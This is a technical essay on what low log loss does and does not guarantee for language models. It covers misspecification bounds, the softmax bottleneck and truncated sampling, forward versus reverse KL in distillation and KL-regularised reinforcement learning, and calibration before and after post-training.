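A low regret in log loss does not guarantee that a misspecified model generates good text. For generated text, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure errors with the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))² = 2 − 2 Σ √[p(x) q(x)]

The sums run over whole sequences. The squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcomes in common, so, unlike the KL divergence, it cannot be infinite. The distance D also limits the loss of quality in generated text, because if every text has a quality score between 0 and 1, the average score of the model's texts is at most D below that of real texts.

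In the realisable case, the maximum-likelihood model chosen from a finite class of N models on the basis of n training sequences satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln (N / δ) / n

Rohatgi and colleagues take this bound from earlier work by Foster, Block and Misra. The proof uses the fact that maximum likelihood can choose a wrong model q only if q's likelihood on the training data is at least that of the true model p, which means that the product of √(q/p) over the n sequences is at least 1. The expected value of this product under p is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability of choosing q is also at most exp(−nD²/2). These probabilities add up to at most δ over all models whose D² is above the bound.

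For a million models, 100,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound on D is 0.019. The average quality score of generated text is then at most 0.019 below that of real text, whether a text has 10 tokens or 10,000. Length matters only if it increases the number of models, as it does when each position has its own parameters.

### An example with two models

Under misspecification, this independence from length can disappear. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class of two models in which maximum likelihood chooses the worse generator. In a version with simple numbers, each text has 100 tokens and follows one of three prompts. After the ordinary prompt (89.9 per cent of cases) and after prompt X (10 per cent), the true text is all a's. After the rare prompt Y (0.1 per cent), it is all b's.

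Model A is perfect except after Y, where it gives a and b probability 1/2 each at every position. Model B is perfect except after X, where one time in five it starts with a wrong b and then continues with a's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the prompt it gets wrong | 100 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Average log loss over all prompts | 0.1 bits | 0.032 bits |
| Share of generated texts with an error | 0.1% | 2% |
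| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.021 |

Maximum likelihood selects B, which produces faulty texts 20 times as often as A. A's log loss includes a penalty for each of the 100 tokens after Y, but a text with 100 errors counts as one faulty text, just as a text with one error does. If the texts were 1,000 tokens long and Y were ten times rarer, the average log losses would not change, but B would produce faulty texts 200 times as often as A.

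Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the sequence length and the size of the log-loss penalty together control how much worse the maximum-likelihood model can be than the best model in the class. Let H be the number of tokens in the sequence and W an upper limit on the ratio of a token's true probability to the model's probability. Apart from constants and terms that vanish with more data, the maximum-likelihood model's squared distance from the true distribution can be as much as H log W times that of the best model in the class. If this ratio has no limit, maximum likelihood can choose a very bad model even when the class contains a nearly perfect one. If the true token probabilities are known, as when a small model learns to copy a large one, mixing a small share of them into the model's probabilities removes the dependence on W.

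### The barrier for next-token objectives

The factor of H remains under other token-level losses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for any method that chooses its forecasts one position at a time, using only its earlier choices and the true probabilities up to that position. For some classes, such a method has an expected squared distance of order H times the smallest possible, even with unlimited data.

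In the proof, the true text is a hidden string of H binary digits. For each position, the learner chooses a forecasting rule that corresponds to a guess at the whole string. The final model fails on one prompt for each different guess. The best model uses the correct string at every position and fails on one prompt out of 2ᴴ. The learner makes its early choices without access to the later digits, so it has to keep changing its guess, and its final model fails on the order of H prompts.

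This theorem has limited implications for language models because its construction makes the best model's error exponentially small and gives each position its own parameters, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at all positions. The example with models A and B does not depend on separate parameters, but it applies only to log loss.

The training data do contain enough information to avoid the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a method by the statisticians Baraud and Birgé. It compares the probabilities that two models give to a complete text, using a function of their ratio u:

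τ(u) = (√(1/u) − 1) / (√(1/u) + 1)

The function τ always lies between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate the comparison. For each model, the ρ-estimator adds up τ over the training texts against each rival and records the highest total. It then chooses the model whose highest total is lowest. In the example, comparing B with A gives about +0.056 for each text after X, which counts against B, and −1 for each text after Y, which counts in B's favour. Weighted by frequency, the average is 0.0056 − 0.0010 = 0.0046 per text, so the ρ-estimator chooses A.

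The fitted model's squared distance from the truth is at most a constant times that of the best model, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The constant in the proof is 68, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the best model is very close to the truth. The method is also impractical for large networks, because it has to search for the best model and its strongest rival at the same time, and because the ratios for whole texts do not split into separate terms for each token.

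A faster method with a similar guarantee probably does not exist for all model classes. Rohatgi and colleagues consider models that compute next-token probabilities from fixed features and a set of learned weights. In the realisable case, ordinary next-token training learns these models efficiently. Under misspecification, no algorithm with polynomial running time can keep the factor below a function such as exp((log H)^0.99), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of H. (The theorem uses the number of features in place of H if it is larger.)

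This result assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, the learner sees random bit strings, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, with some labels wrong. Cryptographers believe that distinguishing these labels from random ones takes nearly exponential time. The proof spreads a faint parity signal over the H tokens of a text, so that each token is almost random but the whole text reveals the parity.

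The theorem does not rule out a factor such as √H. For texts with only two kinds of token, Rohatgi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that reduces the factor to about H/K, for any constant K, by learning blocks of K tokens together. The hardness result also does not cover learners with access to the true token probabilities.

All these results concern the worst case and compare a model with the best in its class. For long texts, even the best model may be far from the true distribution. If the tokens were independent and the squared Hellinger distance per token were only 0.001, the distance for a text of 10,000 tokens would be 1.99 out of a possible 2. A guarantee that the learned model is within some multiple of that distance would be uninformative. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining.

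### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer is one source of misspecification in language models. The network summarises the context in a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. To get the logits, it multiplies h by a matrix W with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Usually d is much smaller than v. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, d is 768 and v is 50,257.

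The log-probabilities after softmax are Wh minus a constant that is the same for every token. So for every context, the vector of v log-probabilities is a linear combination of the same d + 1 vectors: the d columns of W and a vector of ones. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, therefore has rank at most d + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, no setting of the weights can reproduce it, however large the rest of the network is. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2018 and conjectured that natural language exceeds it.

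Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, work out what a model with this limit learns if it minimises cross-entropy. The gradient for the logits is q − p, so for the hidden state it is Wᵀ(q − p), and at the minimum

Wᵀq = Wᵀp

The model matches only d weighted averages of the v true probabilities. Similarly, the independent model of the switching sequence matched the share of heads.

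Their toy model has three tokens, a hidden state of one number and W = (0.55, 0.71, 0.29). With h = 2.55, the token probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the average of W's entries weighted by these probabilities is 0.585. If the true probabilities were about 0, 0.70 and 0.30, the weighted average would be the same, so the model would still predict 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. It would give a third of its probability to a token that never occurs, and its loss would be about 0.59 bits above the entropy of the true distribution.

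### Why truncated sampling helps

Text drawn directly from a language model's probabilities often contains implausible tokens. Most generation programs therefore truncate the distribution by discarding the least likely tokens, then sample from the rest. Common methods keep a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a given level (nucleus sampling).

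Finlayson and colleagues explain why a threshold can work. Suppose the model gives every token at least a fraction s of its true probability. The model's probabilities for all tokens other than i then add up to at least s(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the true probability of token i. This leaves at most 1 − s(1 − pᵢ) for token i, so the model overestimates pᵢ by at most (1 − s)(1 − pᵢ), which is no more than 1 − s. Any token with a model probability above 1 − s must therefore have a true probability above zero. If s is 0.99, for example, discarding tokens with a model probability of 0.01 or less removes every token whose true probability is zero.

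A threshold also removes many possible tokens. In the toy example, Finlayson and colleagues assume that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. The safe threshold is then 1 − 1/1.9 = 0.47, and only the second token passes. The third token is also safe to keep, although the model gives it only 0.17, because every distribution that satisfies both the equation Wᵀq = Wᵀp and the 1.9 limit gives it a nonzero probability. The first token, at 0.33, may be impossible. A cautious method therefore keeps the third token and rejects the first, which no threshold could do because the model gives the first a higher probability.

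They turned this reasoning into a sampling method and tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, using the openings of 5,000 web texts. To save time, they used only about 20 of the constraints in Wᵀq = Wᵀp. They scored the results with MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text. At the usual settings, no method was best for every model size. When they truncated more strictly, the new method beat a comparable threshold method at all four sizes, for example by 89.6 to 87.1 on the largest. At this stricter setting, human judges preferred the new method in 48 per cent of comparisons and the threshold method in 47 per cent.

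Adding more of the constraints improved the MAUVE score, which is evidence that the output layer causes some of the errors. How much it contributes is uncertain, because Finlayson and colleagues say that overestimated probabilities probably have many sources, and a threshold would remove unlikely tokens whatever the cause. Hidden states have remained smaller than vocabularies as models have grown, but developers have paid little attention to the rank limit. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that developers overlook it because nearly everyone truncates when generating text, which hides the errors.

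## Forward and reverse KL divergence

Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, KL(p‖q), which averages log [p(x) / q(x)] over the data. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages log [q(x) / p(x)] over the model's samples, so it penalises different errors.

### What each direction penalises

The forward KL is large when something common in the data has a very low probability under the model, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs. The reverse KL is large when the model often generates something that is rare in the data, and infinite if the model can generate something that never occurs.

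Suppose a sentence has two good continuations, each with probability 0.495, and a garbled one with probability 0.01. One model spreads its probability evenly, and another nearly always gives the first good continuation.

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL in bits | Reverse KL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.91 |

The even model has the lower forward KL, although a third of its output is garbled. The narrow model has the lower reverse KL, although it almost never produces the second good continuation.

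### One Gaussian for two peaks

The standard illustration fits a single Gaussian to data with two separate peaks. Write N(μ, σ²) for a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Half the data come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1). The model's log loss on a value x, in nats, is

½ ln (2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

The average negative log-likelihood over the data is lowest when μ and σ² equal the data's mean and variance. The mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each peak and 9 from the squared distance of the peaks from the centre. Minimising the forward KL therefore gives N(0, 10).

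The reverse KL is lowest very close to N(3, 1) or, equally, N(−3, 1). For nearly all samples from N(3, 1), the data density is half the model density, because the other half of the data is around −3. The log ratio of model density to data density is therefore log 2, or 1 bit, for almost every sample.

| Model | Forward KL in bits | Reverse KL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| N(3, 1) | 11.99 | 0.99 |

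About 25 per cent of samples from N(0, 10) fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2 per cent of the data. N(3, 1) generates only realistic values but misses half the data. If the peaks were at −10 and 10, the forward KL of a model that covers only one peak would rise to 143 bits, but its reverse KL would still be 1 bit.

When the peaks are unequal, a model that fits only one of them has a reverse KL of about log(1/w), where w is that peak's share of the data. This is 0.15 bits for a peak with 90 per cent of the data and 3.3 bits for one with 10 per cent. Fitting the larger peak is the better solution, but training that starts near the smaller one can get stuck there.

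Statisticians call a peak a mode. They describe the forward KL as mode covering (or mass covering) and the reverse KL as mode seeking.

### When the choice matters

Gibbs' inequality holds whichever distribution comes first, so if the model class contains the true distribution, both directions of the KL divergence are minimised there. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fit two kinds of model to a distribution with several peaks. A Gaussian covers the peaks or concentrates on one, depending on the direction, but a model with a separate probability for each outcome fits all the peaks in either direction.

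The two directions also nearly agree close to the minimum. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show this from the gradients. The gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the weights is

Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] ∇ log q(x)

If q(x) / p(x) is close to 1, its natural logarithm is approximately 1 − p(x) / q(x). Substituting this into the gradient of the reverse KL, Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)) ∇ log q(x), gives approximately Σ q(x) ∇ log q(x) − Σ p(x) ∇ log q(x). The first sum is zero because the model's probabilities add up to 1, and the second term, −Σ p(x) ∇ log q(x), is the gradient of the forward KL.

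For the earlier coin with a heads probability of 0.75, a forecast of 0.70 has a forward KL of 0.0089 bits and a reverse KL of 0.0092 bits. A forecast of 0.99 has a forward KL of 0.86 bits and a reverse KL of 0.35 bits.

Treating forward and reverse KL as approximately equal requires the ratio of the model's probability to the true probability to be close to 1 for every outcome, including rare ones. Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a million, the model gives it one in a thousand, and the other probabilities keep their relative proportions. The forward KL is 0.0014 bits, but the reverse KL is 0.0085 bits, about six times as much. The two can therefore differ substantially even for a model with a very low loss.

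### Likelihood and realistic samples

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, used this asymmetry to explain why the recurrent text generators of the time, trained by maximum likelihood, often produced an unlikely prefix and then continued with seemingly random symbols. Bengio and colleagues had blamed this on the network having received real prefixes during training but its own during generation. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some of the real tokens in the training prefixes with the network's own samples.

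Huszár proved that scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum. In the box of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the correct probability of a second head after a first is 0.68. If the network's own sample replaces the first flip, that sample carries no information about the coin, so the best forecast for the real second flip is 0.5. Replacing the first flip half the time gives an optimum of 0.59, so the network would learn the wrong forecast even with unlimited data.

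Huszár argued that maximum likelihood overgeneralises. A model that cannot match the data must still cover everything that occurs, so it also gives probability to things that never occur. To describe what people want from samples, Huszár imagined a judge who knows the true distribution p and finds a sample x less natural the higher −log p(x) is. Minimising the average of −log p(x) alone would lead a model to produce the single most likely output every time. Adding a reward for the model's entropy prevents this, and the combined objective is the reverse KL. Huszár limits the argument to models meant to generate realistic samples and excludes uses such as compression.

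Developers cannot minimise the reverse KL on ordinary text, because it requires p(x) for whatever the model generates, and a corpus provides only samples from p. The gradient of the forward KL is an average of −∇ log q(x) over the data, so samples are enough. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) proves that, among f-divergences, a broad family that includes both directions of the KL, only the forward KL has this property. This practical advantage is enough to justify using the forward KL in pretraining, whether or not its errors are the most acceptable.

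Huszár suggested adversarial training as a substitute. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Training the generator to fool the second network approximately minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. A weighted version runs from the forward KL at one extreme to the reverse KL at the other. Huszár proposed that this is why adversarial networks produced more convincing images than models trained by maximum likelihood.

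Ian Goodfellow, who led the invention of adversarial networks, doubted this explanation in a 2016 tutorial. Adversarial networks trained to approximate the forward KL also produced sharp images. In addition, adversarial networks often generated fewer kinds of image than their capacity allowed, whereas the reverse KL is lowest when a model covers as many modes as it can represent. Goodfellow concluded that something other than the divergence probably caused the missing modes.

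### Entropy equals loss at a stationary point

Zucchet and Linderman give an exact form of the tendency to overgeneralise. A softmax model's log-probability for a token is its logit z minus log Z, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In any one context, the model's entropy and its expected log loss are therefore

- entropy of the model: −Σ q z + log Z
- log loss: −Σ p z + log Z

and the loss exceeds the entropy by Σ (q − p) z. Now multiply the weights of the output layer by 1 + ε, which multiplies every logit by the same factor. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is q − p, so for small ε the loss in this context changes by ε Σ (q − p) z. At a stationary point of training, no small change to the weights alters the average loss to first order, so the average of Σ (q − p) z over contexts is zero. Hence

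average entropy of the model = average log loss = entropy of the data + KL(p‖q)

The model's forecasts are therefore more uncertain than the data, on average, by exactly the remaining divergence. In the softmax bottleneck toy example from the previous section, the true distribution had an entropy of 0.88 bits and the model's extra loss was 0.59 bits. The model's distribution (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) has an entropy of 1.46 bits, which is the sum of those two figures up to rounding. Likewise, the Gaussian fitted to two peaks has an entropy of 3.71 bits, the sum of the data's entropy (3.04 bits) and the forward KL (0.67 bits).

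The proof does not require the model to be close to the true distribution. It uses only the overall scale of the logits, so the identity can hold while the weights are still changing in other ways. Both averages must be taken over the real prefixes in the training data. The identity is weaker than calibration, the subject of the next section, because the model can be overconfident in some contexts if it is too uncertain in others. The identity also cannot separate the data's entropy from the divergence, because it equates the model's entropy only with their sum.

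The same argument does not give such an identity for the reverse KL. At a stationary point, the argument only limits how much the model's log-probabilities vary, which does not determine whether the model's entropy is too high or too low.

### A toy language model

To compare the two directions, Zucchet and Linderman built a model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and a single layer of weights. Each context is a fixed random list of 128 numbers, and a "teacher" gives the correct next-token distribution for it. A "student" with shared weights cannot match the teacher in every context when there are too many contexts. Zucchet and Linderman varied the number of contexts from 192 to 67,584 and trained each student for 40,000 steps.

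With few contexts, the student nearly matched the teacher and had almost the same entropy under either KL direction. With more contexts, minimising the forward KL always produced a student with higher entropy than the teacher. Minimising the reverse KL produced a student with lower entropy than the teacher over a wide range, but higher entropy when there were very many contexts or the teacher spread its probability widely.

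Reverse KL is mode seeking only when the student can follow the teacher reasonably well. It equals −Σ q log p minus the entropy of q, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. If the teacher is nearly uniform, log p is almost the same for every token, so the first term hardly depends on the student, and the second term dominates and favours high entropy. In the limit of a nearly uniform teacher, forward and reverse KL have the same solution. For n contexts described by h numbers each, the student's expected excess entropy over the teacher is about (1 − h/n) times the gap between the teacher's entropy and its maximum. With h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student loses 94 per cent of the structure in the teacher's forecasts by this measure.

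They also trained students on the weighted Jensen–Shannon family that Huszár had used. As the weight moved towards the reverse KL, entropy fell smoothly early in training but abruptly at convergence.

### Entropy in pretrained models

Pretraining runs usually stop before convergence, so the identity might fail in practice. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They averaged entropy and loss over about two million tokens per model, and the two agreed closely in both families. Larger models had lower loss and therefore lower entropy.

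After supervised fine-tuning, which uses the log loss on a smaller set of examples, the OLMo 2 models satisfied the identity on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. The proof predicts this because it covers only the data on which training has become stationary. Although the objective was still the forward KL, entropy fell during fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data have low entropy.

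Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to leak probability to outcomes outside the data rather than to be overconfident about likely tokens. The match between entropy and loss supports the claim that models are not overconfident, on average over contexts. It is weaker evidence that they leak probability, because excess entropy could also come from spreading probability too evenly among tokens that do occur.

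### Separating the divergence from the sampling

Distillation trains a small student model to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher's probabilities are available, so developers can use either direction of the KL divergence. They can also take the prefixes from the teacher's text (off-policy distillation) or from the student's (on-policy distillation).

The direction of the KL and the source of the training text are often chosen together. The chain rule splits a sequence-level KL into token-level KLs, averaged over prefixes drawn from the first distribution in the KL, so the reverse KL requires text from the student and the forward KL requires text from the teacher. On-policy distillation trains on the student's text, typically with the reverse KL, and reduces entropy, but it is unclear which of the two choices causes the reduction.

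Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence from that of the prefixes by defining the loss at the token level. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems, with teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested all four combinations of divergence and prefix type with each teacher, for a total of 12 runs of 800 steps. On a separate set of problems, the forward KL raised the student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it for every teacher and both kinds of prefix. On-policy prefixes gave higher entropy than off-policy ones, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the divergence. So the reverse KL explains the low entropy of on-policy distillation, and the student's own prefixes slightly counteract it. Each combination had only one run per teacher, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

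Lower entropy did not clearly make the student better. Students trained with the forward KL were less accurate when sampled at full randomness, partly because they were more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. With less random sampling, all 12 students scored between 43.0 and 46.3 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent before distillation. Zucchet and Linderman had not tuned the settings for accuracy.

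The reverse KL did more damage in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student given extra information about the solution. That information makes the teacher more certain, which lowers the student's entropy, and the lower entropy carries over to the next teacher. In experiments on chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed under the reverse KL. It also collapsed under an intermediate divergence when the teacher was always the current student, but using an average of the student's recent weights as the teacher prevented this.

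### Reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL fit

The reverse KL also appears in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. If training only maximises the average reward of the model's texts, the optimum puts all the probability on the texts with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences.

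Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model q₀ with which this stage starts:

J(q) = average of R(x) over q − β KL(q‖q₀)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, both terms fit into one average over the model's samples:

J(q) = −β × average over q of log [q(x) / (q₀(x) exp(R(x)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of q₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) over all texts, and define the target q*(x) = q₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z. Then

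J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Z does not depend on q, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to q*, a version of the starting model reweighted towards high-reward outputs.

Korbak and colleagues interpret q* as a posterior, with the starting model q₀ as the prior and exp(R(x)/β) as the likelihood, so a text with zero probability under q₀ also has zero probability under q*. They admit that this interpretation offers little help in choosing β and does not explain some measured regularities, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of the divergence from q₀.

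Fitting the same target in the forward direction amounts to sampling texts from q₀, weighting each by exp(R(x)/β), and training with the ordinary log loss, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is very small, only the correct samples matter. Reinforcement learning thus differs from pretraining in both its target and the direction of its KL, and either difference could reduce diversity.

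### Does the reverse direction cause the loss of diversity?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is usually to blame. For two answers a and b, the definition of q* gives

q*(a) / q*(b) = [q₀(a) / q₀(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

Suppose a starting model gives probability 0.3 to correct answer A, 0.1 to correct answer B, and 0.6 to a wrong answer. A has reward 1 and the wrong answer has reward 0. The table shows the target for two possible rewards for B.

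| Reward for B | β | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00005 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0 |

If A and B have equal rewards, A stays three times as likely as B for every β. If B has a slightly higher reward, the ratio depends on β, and weak regularisation puts nearly all the probability on B. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of B to A by e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A model that fits this target perfectly has almost no diversity, whichever divergence is used to fit it.

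The formula also predicts when the preference switches from the more familiar answer to the better one. For a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should happen at β = 0.132, and it happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

If the penalty term is reversed to KL(q₀‖q), the optimum is proportional to q₀(x) / (Λ − R(x)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. The procedure is still not a forward-KL fit, because its gradient does not match that of a forward KL to any fixed target. A mode-covering penalty therefore does not guarantee a diverse model.

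Their remedy gives each answer y above a quality threshold the reward of one good answer z that was already likely under q₀, plus β ln(q₀(z)/q₀(y)). In the example with equal rewards, B would get an extra β ln 3, and the target would give A and B the same probability. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that earned a reward of 1 for printing either "1" or "2". With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. With the adjusted rewards, many runs gave both about equally often.

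This experiment shows that changing the target can preserve diversity, but the original target does not fully explain the collapse. With equal rewards, the original target keeps the starting ratio of the two answers. Most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", which was more likely at the start. The others settled on "2", which is never the more likely answer under that target, so those runs cannot have reached it.

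In a test on open-ended questions, the adjusted rewards raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer to between 4.14 and 4.62, compared with 3.96 under a standard method. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve and stayed below the starting model's level.

A limited model class can produce collapse even when the target is diverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this for rewards of 0 and 1. From the definition of q*,

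KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖q₀) − (share of correct answers) / β + log Z

Suppose a starting model q₀ gives each of 1,000 correct answers a probability of 0.0004 and gets the question wrong 60 per cent of the time. The target for a small β keeps all 1,000 answers and removes the errors, but the network can represent only two distributions. The first spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers but makes errors 2 per cent of the time, and its divergence from q₀ is 0.8 nats. The second always gives the same correct answer, and its divergence is 7.8 nats, which is 7 nats higher. At β = 0.01, the second's greater accuracy contributes only 2 nats in its favour, so the first fits better. At β = 0.001 it contributes 20 nats, so the second fits better.

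Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this kind of misfit is the main problem. Their target distribution removes wrong answers and leaves the relative proportions of the correct ones unchanged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match this target, using a family of divergences in which a parameter α runs from 0 for the forward KL to 1 for the reverse KL. The model writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 test problems.

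At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems at least once than any other method tested. At values near 1, it succeeded more often on a single attempt but stopped solving some problems. Of the problems that the starting model solved in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts, 14 became unsolved at α = 0.999, compared with 3 at α = 0.25. Because the target was the same in every run, these results are good evidence that the direction of the divergence affects diversity.

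Regularisation strength had a similar effect. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, left 21 of these hard problems unsolved with no KL penalty, but only 3 with β = 0.1. GRPO with the penalty still minimises reverse KL, so minimising reverse KL need not lose many solutions. Without the penalty, GRPO only maximises reward, and the reverse KL to the target is no longer defined.

It remains unclear whether the direction matters because it changes the optimum or because it changes the path of training. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* reports informally that reinforcement learning tended to collapse even when its target resembled ordinary pretraining data. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training, but have not yet tested this. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at a high α from the start, the path would matter; otherwise, the optimum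 within the limited model class would be the more likely cause.

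## What a low loss guarantees about calibration and samples

Training a model to a low log loss tends to make its probabilities match how often things happen, which is called calibration. Calibration doesn't make a model's statements true, and under some conditions it requires some of them to be false. A low loss per token is also a poor predictor of how often a model will produce a good long answer, even when given many tries.

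### Calibration and easy improvements

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is a weaker property than having the right probabilities. For the box of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, a model that always forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads is calibrated because half of all flips are heads, but it does not use the evidence from earlier flips.

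Miscalibration raises the log loss, and a simple adjustment can remove it. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of c on a large group of questions, and this answer is right for a share a of them. Now multiply the probability of the preferred answer by e^τ and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ nats

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c exceeds a, so a small negative τ lowers the loss. If c equals a, no value of τ lowers the loss, because the expression is convex and has its minimum at τ = 0.

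If a model is 70 per cent confident and 60 per cent accurate, the best adjustment lowers its confidence to 60 per cent and saves 0.023 nats per question. In general, the saving is at least 2(c − a)² nats, where c is the confidence and a is the accuracy. So if adjusting the confidence could save no more than 0.001 nats, confidence and accuracy differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves a more general result, in which the adjustment can be any smooth function of the model's logits.

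This argument requires only that the network can represent the adjustment and that training has found it. Like the entropy identity in the previous section, it does not require the model to be close to the true distribution.

### Calibration over meanings

For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability of a single token, such as "B". Open questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer. The model's confidence in Paris is the total probability of all texts with that meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equivalence also holds for meanings, so a model's confidence in its preferred meaning is calibrated exactly when no adjustment to that meaning's total probability, based on the confidence alone, would lower the loss.

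A network can only make such an adjustment one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the answer will have the preferred meaning if a certain token comes next. To multiply the weight of that meaning by e^τ, the network has to multiply the token's probability by 1 − g + g e^τ and then rescale. Reducing a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 requires e^τ = 0.64. Before rescaling, the network multiplies the probability of a first token that commits it to Paris (g = 1) by 0.64, and the probability of one that leaves the chance of Paris at 0.7 by 0.75. It therefore has to estimate its final answer before it produces the first word.

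Nakkiran and colleagues infer that base models should be calibrated on questions they answer directly, but not necessarily on problems they solve by writing out their reasoning. They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

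Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100 per cent of them.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier to learn. The results fit the theory well, but the theory assumes that pretraining a large network removes every adjustment that would be easy to learn, which nobody has proved.

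### Calibration after post-training

Rewarding correct answers does not keep a model calibrated. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which match their chances of being right. If it samples with these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60 per cent of the time, but its confidence, measured by how often its samples agree, is 100 per cent.

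The evidence mostly shows that post-training worsens calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. The reward may favour overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work in which reward models gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct.

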